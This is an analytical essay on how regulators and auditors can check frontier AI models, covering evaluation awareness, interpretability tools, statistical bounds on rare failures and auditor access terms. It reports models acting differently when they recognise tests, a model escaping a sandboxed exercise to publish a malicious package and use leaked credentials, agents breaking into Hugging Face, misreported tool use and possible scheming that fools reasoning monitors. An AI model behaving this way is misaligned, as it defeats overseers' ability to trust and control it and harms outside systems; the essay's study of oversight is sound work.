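For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic estimated how often recognising a test affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the behavioural audit, and another model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects recognising the test to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the system card gives little idea of how the choices changed. If the model behaved better because it recognised the tests, the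 audit makes it look safer than it is, and a regulator who knew only the 43 per cent figure could not correct for that.

Verbalisers take too much computation for even Anthropic to use everywhere. A verbaliser writes about 500 tokens to describe the activations at a single token, so describing a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts to examine, and they may miss the relevant ones. In a test where Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer, the verbaliser's descriptions contained signs of evaluation awareness less often than the model's output mentioned it openly, apparently because the 50 sampled words often missed the relevant passage.

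### What a positive finding is worth

A suspicious feature or description is a lead that an auditor has to confirm some other way. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had written "vodka", the only obvious cue. Researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that somebody had translated prompts into English for the training data but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

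A lead can also suggest the wrong explanation. In another test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception, so an auditor who searched for that word might have concluded that the model was trying to deceive the user. But the references appeared only at the answer, not in the words leading up to it. A separate method, which traces how features affect the output, showed that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator and then relied mostly on its own result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

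Steering, which means altering a model's activations as it runs, can test whether a suspected property affects its behaviour. In one experiment, the instructions to Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of the model's activations, then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's activations, it gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random direction had less effect. This is good evidence that the model's representation of the reward influenced its choice. But the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the publicly available service. A regulator checking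 the result would need to run the experiment on the company's own system.

False alarms matter more when the property is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and that a tool flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. It will flag 16 models with a hidden goal and 98 without one, so only 14 per cent of its warnings are right. If a second test is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, about 57 per cent of the models flagged by both have a hidden goal. Two tools that read the same activations may well make the same mistakes, so an experiment on the model's behaviour is more valuable as a second test than another reading of its activations.

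Auditors can also misuse internal evidence without noticing. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small language model write reports on 60 passages of AI policy. In one version of the test, the model received internal evidence that belonged to a different passage. Human reviewers judged that 39 of the 60 reports were largely correct but seriously misused this evidence, and only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The reports cited about 9.7 pieces of evidence on average, compared with 10.1 when the model received the right evidence. A stronger model might have noticed the mismatch, but a regulator still shouldn't take an audit report more seriously just because it cites a lot of internal evidence.

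Success in auditing games may not carry over to goals that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations, which could make planted behaviours easier to find. Taylor and colleagues note that deliberate training could also make them harder to find, because a model that has learned to underperform directly doesn't need to reason about it in writing, where an auditor might see it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours help as much with natural ones. The grader reasoning and the switches into Russian arose without anybody planting them, so internal inspection can find natural behaviours. But nobody can calculate its success rate on them, because nobody knows how many it has missed.

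## Can any audit show that a dangerous property is absent?

Many of the published claims that matter most for safety are that a dangerous property is absent. Examples include "Tern 4 has no hidden goals" and the statement in Anthropic's August risk report that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. One clear failure would refute such a claim, but no number of clean tests can prove it. Clean tests can only put an upper limit on how common the failure is, and that limit depends on assumptions that may be wrong. Anthropic lists some ways they could be wrong among the report's limitations, including that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

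### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose an auditor tests Tern 4 on 10,000 tasks, drawn at random from the work customers will give it, and it does nothing dangerous in any of them. If the model fails at a rate p, its chance of passing all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect record 5 per cent of the time, so the auditor solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

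For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000. If customers use Tern 4 ten million times a day, the tests can't rule out 3,000 failures a day, though the true number may well be zero. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the auditor would need 30 million clean tests.

The calculation also depends on the tests being independent and the auditor noticing every failure. If the 10,000 tests were 100 prompts, each repeated 100 times, and the failure depends on the prompt, the auditor has tested only about 100 situations and the bound is 3 per cent. If the grader recognises only 60 per cent of failures, the bound for 10,000 independent tests rises from 3/n to 5/n, which corresponds to 5,000 failures a day.

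Limiting the number of failures also does not limit how bad the worst one could be. Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, in *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, estimated the cost of AI agents' mistakes in 25,400 coding sessions. The costliest 1 per cent of sessions accounted for 20 per cent of the total cost. Two statistical distributions fitted the data best, one with a cutoff on extreme costs and one without. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest session would typically cost about $10,000 under the first and about $760,000 under the second. So even a fairly large sample left the worst case uncertain by a factor of 76.

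### Do the tests resemble real use?

The 3/n bound applies only if the tests are a random sample of real use, and an unrepresentative sample can be far more misleading than a small one. Suppose Tern 4 misbehaves only when it has control of a bank account, which happens in 1 of every 1,000 uses, and then only a tenth of the time. At 10 million uses a day, that makes 1,000 failures a day. If none of the tests involves a bank account, the model will pass them all, whether there are 10,000 or 10 million. But 30 tests that give it control of a bank account would have a 96 per cent chance of revealing the problem.

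In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its access credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's live database.

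Anthropic says its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company regularly ran cybersecurity exercises, but none had mixed signs that the exercise was simulated with signs that it was real while also having no intended solution within the permitted targets, so more tests of the old kind would not have helped. Anthropic has since added tests like this but thinks other gaps likely remain.

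One way to make tests resemble real use is to build them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how researchers at OpenAI take conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They use the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Across three model releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured in real use.

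The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They think this was mainly because the simulated environment differed from the live service. If some other failure were also 21 times as common in use as in the tests, 10,000 tests without a failure could not rule out a rate of up to 63 in 10,000 in use, instead of 3 in 10,000.

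The method also needs conversations that a regulator may not have. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real users' conversations because they are private. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Estimates made with WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. That is good enough for a rough estimate of common problems in chat, but the researchers didn't check whether WildChat works for agents that use tools.

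### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, running more tests that it recognises will not show how it behaves at other times. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from six kinds of standard test as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The standard tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same rate as for real ones.

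A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily do so unprompted. References to being evaluated appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in 26.8 per cent of tests for scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own), 1.2 per cent of tests for cheating on tasks, and none of the tests of ability. They appeared in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. These references were most common in the tests that a regulator looking for hidden goals would be most likely to use.

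There is good evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that this recognition had already influenced the results of alignment tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. Covert behaviour increased when they deleted passages where the model reasoned that it was in a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had lacked them. The effect was partial, perhaps because deleting the visible reasoning doesn't remove whatever produced it.

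Anthropic has reported a good deal of test recognition in its own models. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange (Fortune, 2025). A year later, Anthropic reported 43 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.2. That figure comes from a different method, so the two do not show a trend, but Mythos 5.2 did score higher than three earlier models measured the same way. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that probes on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights found internal signs of test recognition that increased predictably with size, which is a reason to expect further increases.

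A model that thinks it is being tested may also behave worse. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic recreated the incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. On the real internet, they might have refrained, or they might have convinced themselves that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 apparently did, so Anthropic is cautious about generalising from these results.

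Models can also adapt to the person asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, an August 2026 study from the non-profit lab Transluce. The coding tool Claude Code puts the user's email address into the model's context, and they used this to present Claude with 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude then did four kinds of task unrelated to the user's identity: predicting its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimating its chance of solving hard problems, grading answers, and responding to borderline harmful requests.

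With well-known people in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it would solve the problems. It refused their borderline requests about as often as anyone else's. These average differences are small, but some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. With Emily Bender, also well known, it was 14 points more likely to treat them as suspicious. When Zhong and colleagues tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families, reported confidence fell in 22, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

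Unknown people with the same affiliations as the famous ones caused smaller shifts in the same direction. An inspector who logs in with an official address might therefore see slightly different behaviour from what the public sees. Testing from ordinary-looking accounts would be an easy precaution. Zhong and colleagues describe the effects they found as not obviously harmful, and none of this shows that a model would hide a dangerous ability from an inspector.

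Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check whether it behaves differently when it recognises the user. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned recognising the user in 30 per cent of its reasoning traces, and the Chinese model GLM-4.6 did so in 64 per cent. In the latest GPT and Claude models the figure is below 3 per cent, although their behaviour still shifts. Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception, at 63 per cent. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of its audits from transcripts in which the model didn't mention being in an evaluation, and conceded that this was "far from enough".

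Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors have to sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking" (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that auditors can't anticipate new problems by sampling real interactions. His objection seems right for release decisions, since there are no real interactions with the new model yet. OpenAI's simulations are a partial answer, but a new model may attract uses that nobody tried with the old one.

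### Can internal inspection close the gap?

Unlike testing, internal inspection can look for a property that the model's behaviour conceals. It can also improve the tests. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, an online discussion thread, quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes an experiment of this kind. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. When they suppressed it during the automated audit, misaligned behaviour increased moderately. Suppressing other directions, including random ones, had much less effect. With this direction suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than the earlier Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did in their normal state. An auditor without access to the activations could not have run this experiment.

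An inspection that finds nothing can't show that a model has no dangerous properties, because nobody has a complete list of what to look for. A probe for lying doesn't detect a preference for one country's interests, and an auditor who has run 50 probes has learned nothing about any property they don't test for. Verbalisers, which describe a model's activations in words, can reveal things nobody was looking for, but they are too slow to apply to more than a sample of the model's work.

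Auditors also don't know how often their tools miss a hidden goal that arose naturally. They can measure this only for planted goals. Anthropic's agents found the planted motive in the hidden-objective game in at most 15 per cent of attempts when they had a verbaliser but couldn't search the training data. If every attempt had an independent 15 per cent chance of success, it would take 19 failed attempts to bring the chance of having missed the goal below 5 per cent. In practice the attempts are not independent, because whatever makes one search fail will often make the next one fail too. Nobody can do even this calculation for natural goals, because there is no known answer to check the results against.

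Verbalisers can also produce explanations that read well but are wrong, as Anthropic warns in its assessment of the cybersecurity incidents. The company compared their output with that of a second tool, which scores how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word, and treated agreement between the two as meaningful. Even so, it found only weak internal evidence that Mythos 5 was less sure than it claimed that it was in a simulation. A simpler behavioural experiment was more revealing. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1 per cent of its actions.

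In Yoo's study, a small language model wrote audit reports on passages of AI policy. It often misused internal evidence from the wrong passage, and internal evidence from the right passage did not help. Reviewers scored each report from 1 to 5. When the model was given extracts and notes from the passage itself as extra evidence, its reports averaged 4.52 for how well they tied their claims to the text and 4.68 for usefulness. With internal evidence instead, those averages were 3.25 and 4.00.

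With both kinds of evidence, usefulness rose to 4.92, the best result in the study, although some misuse of the internal evidence remained. Yoo cautions that the combined package was much larger than the extracts alone, so the improvement may have come from its size. Most worryingly, the auditing model cited 93 per cent of the available sparse autoencoder labels, such as "transparency" or "accountability", when they belonged to the passage and 96 per cent when they belonged to a different one. It apparently cited them because they were easy to read.

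Yoo tested an auditing model rather than human auditors, and the model could find the answers in the passage, which an auditor looking for a hidden goal cannot do. But regulators could use the method in real audits by giving some auditors internal evidence from a different model, without telling them, and checking whether they reached the same verdict as the other auditors. If they did, the internal evidence probably contributed little.

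Better tools might not uncover deliberate concealment, because theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer could give a model a hidden trigger that no efficient test could detect.

### Flagged and cleared models

A regulator needs to know how often a tool is right about the models it clears, as well as those it flags. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 1,000 models had a hidden goal, and the tool flagged 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest, so only 14 per cent of its warnings were right. It cleared 882 harmless models and 4 with a hidden goal, so the chance that a cleared model had one was about 0.5 per cent, down from 2 per cent before the audit.

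The result depends heavily on how good the tool is and how common hidden goals are. In this table, the false-alarm rate is always 10 per cent.

| Models with a hidden goal | Detection rate | Chance of a hidden goal if flagged | Chance of a hidden goal if cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 15% | 3% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 67% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 15% | 27% | 19% |

A tool that detects only 15 per cent of hidden goals is almost useless for showing that a model has none. If the tool finds nothing, the estimated chance that the model has a hidden goal falls only from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent, or from 20 per cent to 19 per cent. The company could still truthfully announce that an audit had found no hidden goals.

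Since nobody knows what share of real models have hidden goals, a regulator can't fill in the last two columns. But it can calculate how much a clean result should lower the odds of a hidden goal. The result multiplies those odds by the tool's miss rate divided by the share of harmless models the tool clears. For the better tool, that is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, so the odds fall by more than three-quarters whatever they were before. For the weaker one, it is 0.85/0.9, or about 0.94, so they fall by only about 6%. A company that publishes a clean result without the tool's detection rate leaves out the most important number for interpreting it.

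### Bounded risk

Regulators in other fields don't demand proof of absence either. If a new drug causes no cases of a side effect in a trial of 3,000 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the same 3/n rule. Drug regulators approve such drugs anyway and keep collecting reports of side effects afterwards. Aviation regulators accept a risk of catastrophic system failure in an airliner if it is below about one in a billion flight hours, and they don't require a billion hours of test flights to confirm it.

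This is a good argument for accepting a bound on the risk, but the bound is harder to establish for AI. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which a drug can't do. Aircraft engineers can also calculate very low failure rates from the rates of separate parts. For example, if two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A language model has no such parts. A company can add safeguards around it, but the calculation works only if they fail independently of the model. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the incident transcripts, some would have stopped the attacks. The ones that read the model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

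OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, and explains where each falls short. Combining methods reduces the risk of missing a dangerous property only to the extent that the methods miss different things.

To support a claim that a property is absent, an auditor needs to name the property and the tests, and state how likely the tests were to detect it. Williams and colleagues came close to this when they predicted in advance that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003 per cent or more after the release of GPT-5.4. They had roughly 700,000 real replies to search, and assumed they would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times. A type at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If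 there were up to ten new types, the chance of missing at least one was at most 5 per cent.

The audit found no new types. At 10 million replies a day, an unnoticed type could still occur almost 300 times a day. The researchers also excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments. The weakest part is the assumption that the audit would detect everything that appears ten times. Their main evidence for this is that it would have found calculator hacking in an earlier model, but that behaviour was relatively common.

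Anthropic's search for further break-ins shows why detection power needs checking. In July Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a search that misses just over half of all incidents would still find all four about 5 per cent of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than any that remain, since Anthropic had already found them once.

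To test a claim about hidden goals, the company or the regulator could plant 20 goals in copies of Tern 4, then have auditors examine the copies and the original without knowing which was which. Even if the auditors found all 20, their miss rate could be as high as 14 per cent, and goals that arise on their own might be harder to find than planted ones. After such a result, Northmere could write that auditors with stated tools and hours had found all 20 planted goals of named kinds, and none in Tern 4 itself. That claim would be much narrower than "Tern 4 has no hidden goals", but a regulator could check every part of it.

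## How much access does each kind of audit need, and on what terms?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more access to a model than its customers have. An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies may establish that a model does something, but usually can't work out why, and so has little basis for predicting what it would do in untested situations. An auditor with the weights can look for the cause in the model's activations, calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful reply more likely, or train the model a little further to see whether a suppressed behaviour comes back.

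Later experiments gave this argument mixed support. In AuditBench, the most effective tools for finding planted behaviours didn't read the weights or activations. A newer reason for white-box access is that models may recognise when they are being tested, according to Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception. Companies are reluctant to give that much access, so a regulator needs to know which audits require it.

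### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor with little access can compensate with more data or computing power. They simulated the auditor with a small neural network, trained it for one audit task at a time, and varied the three resources together. They measured access by the number of the audited model's layers the auditor could see, data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the number of weights in the auditor's network. They ran each combination 64 times.

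The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a bank's model approves 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women, the gap is 0.10. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and allowed the auditor between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Among auditing networks with at least 10,000 weights, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger auditing network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but seeing more of the model's layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

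Access to the model's internals helps so little because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and any customer can see those outputs. The auditor just needs enough of them. Comparing the approval rates of 50 men and 50 women gives a standard error of up to √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, as large as the gap in the example. With 5,000 of each, it is at most 0.01. A regulator checking a fairness claim would therefore gain more from being allowed to run many queries than from having the weights.

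In the second task, the company cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different query. For example, a regulator might submit the details of an applicant the model would reject, and the bank might return the decision for a similar applicant the model would approve. The researchers made the substitution hard to spot by choosing the nearest input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

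They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. With only the model's predictions, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data and compute the auditor had, because a yes or no alone doesn't show which application it belongs to.

Access to the raw score behind each decision raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. Access to the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05. The first layer probably helped because it preserves details that later layers discard. Together these gains bring the average AUROC to about 0.69, which is still poor, although the average includes auditors with very little data. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

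A company trying to fool an auditor who can see every layer would have to fake a consistent set of activations, which is harder than changing a no to a yes. An auditor who held the weights wouldn't need a detector, because running the query again would expose the false answer. So the experiment is most relevant when the company keeps the weights and gives the auditor only what the model computes.

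### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with public weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a dataset that labels each reply as honest or a lie. In the training transcripts, a user asked whether a statement was true, and separate instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The detector saw the question and the reply but not the instructions.

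A detector given only the text and the word probabilities improved from an AUROC of about 0.73 with 100 transcripts to 0.90 with 3,000. When it was also given the hidden layer closest to the output, it reached 0.92 with just 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Adding that one layer therefore improved detection more than using 30 times as many transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

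The benefit of full access varied by model. Using the text alone, the detector scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and full access brought both to about 0.99. Mistral was also the only one of the four models where using deeper layers kept improving the score and where more data could replace those layers. A regulator that set its access requirement by testing Gemma would have required too little access to Mistral.

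The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With all the layers and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. If the scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor tolerates false alarms on 10 per cent of honest replies, the detector would catch about 98 per cent of lies at an AUROC of 0.99, but only about 25 per cent at 0.67.

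The detectors did no better than guessing in one of the new settings, where the model gives a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions. They scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral. More data usually made results on new kinds of lies slightly worse once the detector had access to hidden layers, and more access sometimes did too. Goyal and colleagues think the detectors may have partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. Consistent with this, Llama's score fell least in a setting where the model may also have been told to lie. A company that trained a detector on one kind of lie could honestly report a score of 0.99, but a regulator would need to test the detector on other kinds before relying on it.

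It is uncertain how much of this applies to a model like Tern 4. Each classifier in the first two tasks took five numbers as input and had fewer than 900 weights. The language models were realistic, but they lied in benchmark exercises, usually because they were instructed to, and a regulator is more worried about lies a model tells without instruction. Some published results are the best of 64 runs, chosen by test score, and a real auditor wouldn't know which run to choose. The experiments also didn't test access to weights, training data or company documents, and no task involved searching for a hidden goal. On the other hand, a cleverer method might do better with the same resources.

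Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules on auditing specify access, data and compute together for each purpose. A company that refuses to share activations could then offer more queries instead. Their results suggest that a regulator could accept that offer for a fairness audit and, with some loss of accuracy, for familiar kinds of lie. More queries would be a poor substitute if the regulator suspected the company of falsifying answers.

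### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues base the access an audit needs on how confident the public should be in its conclusions. Their AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best.

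Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced AI companies. At this level, auditors see more non-public information than at AAL-1, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4 they assume even less, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception by the company that would materially change their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues don't think either of these two levels is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

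METR's ten-business-day review of Claude Mythos 5.1, in which much of the evidence came from Anthropic, looks like AAL-1. Its eleven-week review inside the company looks closer to AAL-2, although METR studied only one question. To reach AAL-4, auditors would presumably have to establish that the logs they saw were complete and that the model they examined was the one in use. Cryptographic proofs and attestation are early tools for confirming which model is in use, but they wouldn't reveal that an employee had left an email out of the files.

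Audit findings can go out of date within days or weeks, so a longer audit isn't necessarily better. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. They also want periodic deep reviews of governance and other things that change slowly, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated checks on how the live service behaves.

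### Why the final version is not enough

An audit just before release can come too late, because companies use and test models internally long before they release them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main model involved was an internal one, so a regulator that inspected models only just before release would not yet have seen it. Audits need not depend on a release date. In METR's pilot early that year, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

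Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives a different reason to start audits early. A scheming model could escape detection in its final version only if it avoided misbehaving when observed and its reasoning was too obscure for outsiders to predict what it would do unobserved. An earlier snapshot might not meet both conditions. For instance, it might write openly about gaming its training, and later training might remove such statements but not the aim behind them. An auditor who saw only the final snapshot would have no sign that this had happened.

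Apollo Research is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to spot during training, and writes that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge outside experiments. It also plans to carry out these assessments, so it would benefit if they became standard. But Apollo is right that a company that keeps its snapshots and training records has evidence about a model's history that no test of the finished model can replace.

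Apollo Research's most limited proposal gives the auditor access only to snapshots of the model. The company could run the auditor's tests on the snapshots and send back the results, or let the auditor question them directly and follow up on their answers. With broader access, the auditor would inspect the training data and rewards. Tests on snapshots can show that a model schemes in an artificial scenario, but the auditor needs the training records to tell whether the company's real training repeatedly rewarded scheming.

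Apollo Research also wants auditors to review the decisions a company made during training. For example, a company might notice alarming passages in a model's reasoning and add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. This may be sensible the first time, but after twenty rounds the model may have learned to write acceptable reasoning whatever it actually does, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would be useless. A log of what the company saw and how it responded would reveal the problem while disclosing much less than the training data would. All these reviews could run alongside training, so they need not delay a release.

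The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests testing whenever a model overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, whether during training or after release. Other triggers would be a significant update, a new tool such as web search, a longer context window (how much text the model can handle at once), or outside research that lets users get more out of the same model. A regulator could turn this list into a rule for when a company must undergo a new audit. The last trigger is the hardest to apply because it may occur without any change by the company.

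### Six days at OpenAI

Auditors usually get less access than these proposals call for. *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the think tank IAPS, lists METR, Apollo Research and CAISI (the US government's centre for testing AI) among the evaluators that lack the time and model access for rigorous testing.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and answered seven agreed questions. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents from training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation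 and its plans to fix the problem.

The researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts were extremely long, and each person would have had to read more than 70 a day to finish them on site. The researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, so even this short investigation needed a lot of computing.

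The researchers couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could rerun the model under slightly different conditions to find out what caused its behaviour. The researchers had to use the records to infer why the agents acted as they did.

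Some of the terms improved during the work. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the team back to clarify how it had assembled the data, and then again to provide a more complete set of transcripts after the researchers pointed out gaps. METR thought the additional data greatly strengthened the report.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private report had more than a hundred. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

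OpenAI also published its own account of the break-in, partly based on the investigation. METR did not see that account before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope. The investigation therefore provides independent evidence about the incident but was not an audit of what OpenAI told the public.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced much broader terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team "employee-like access" to bring evaluators' understanding of the company's systems closer to the company's own. People in the field call such a team embedded evaluators. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

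Dmytro Sizov of the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space, and internal tools at roughly the level available to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. He also reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. An embedded evaluator can follow up on something unexpected in a document or conversation, unlike an investigator with seven agreed questions.

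Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's earlier reviews but has since given it up. It can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

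As written, these terms are better than those at OpenAI, which let the company redact almost anything non-public. However, three weeks later METR published a heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed under a similarly broad redaction right. METR had begun that work in August, which may be why the narrower terms didn't apply. In a review published five days after the announcement, Jurkovic and colleagues say that METR had agreed to do the assessment under the old terms and expected different terms for later work.

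So the November assessment doesn't show how the new redaction limits work in practice. Their effect will depend largely on how the categories are worded. If a category covers any information about training methods, Anthropic could remove much the same evidence about research speed as before. A regulator drafting its own terms could require the company to name the category for each redaction and let a third party settle disputes.

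### Can the company still control the audit?

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks, though a bank can't remove its supervisor for writing a critical report. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), written after Anthropic first promised embedded evaluators in September, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

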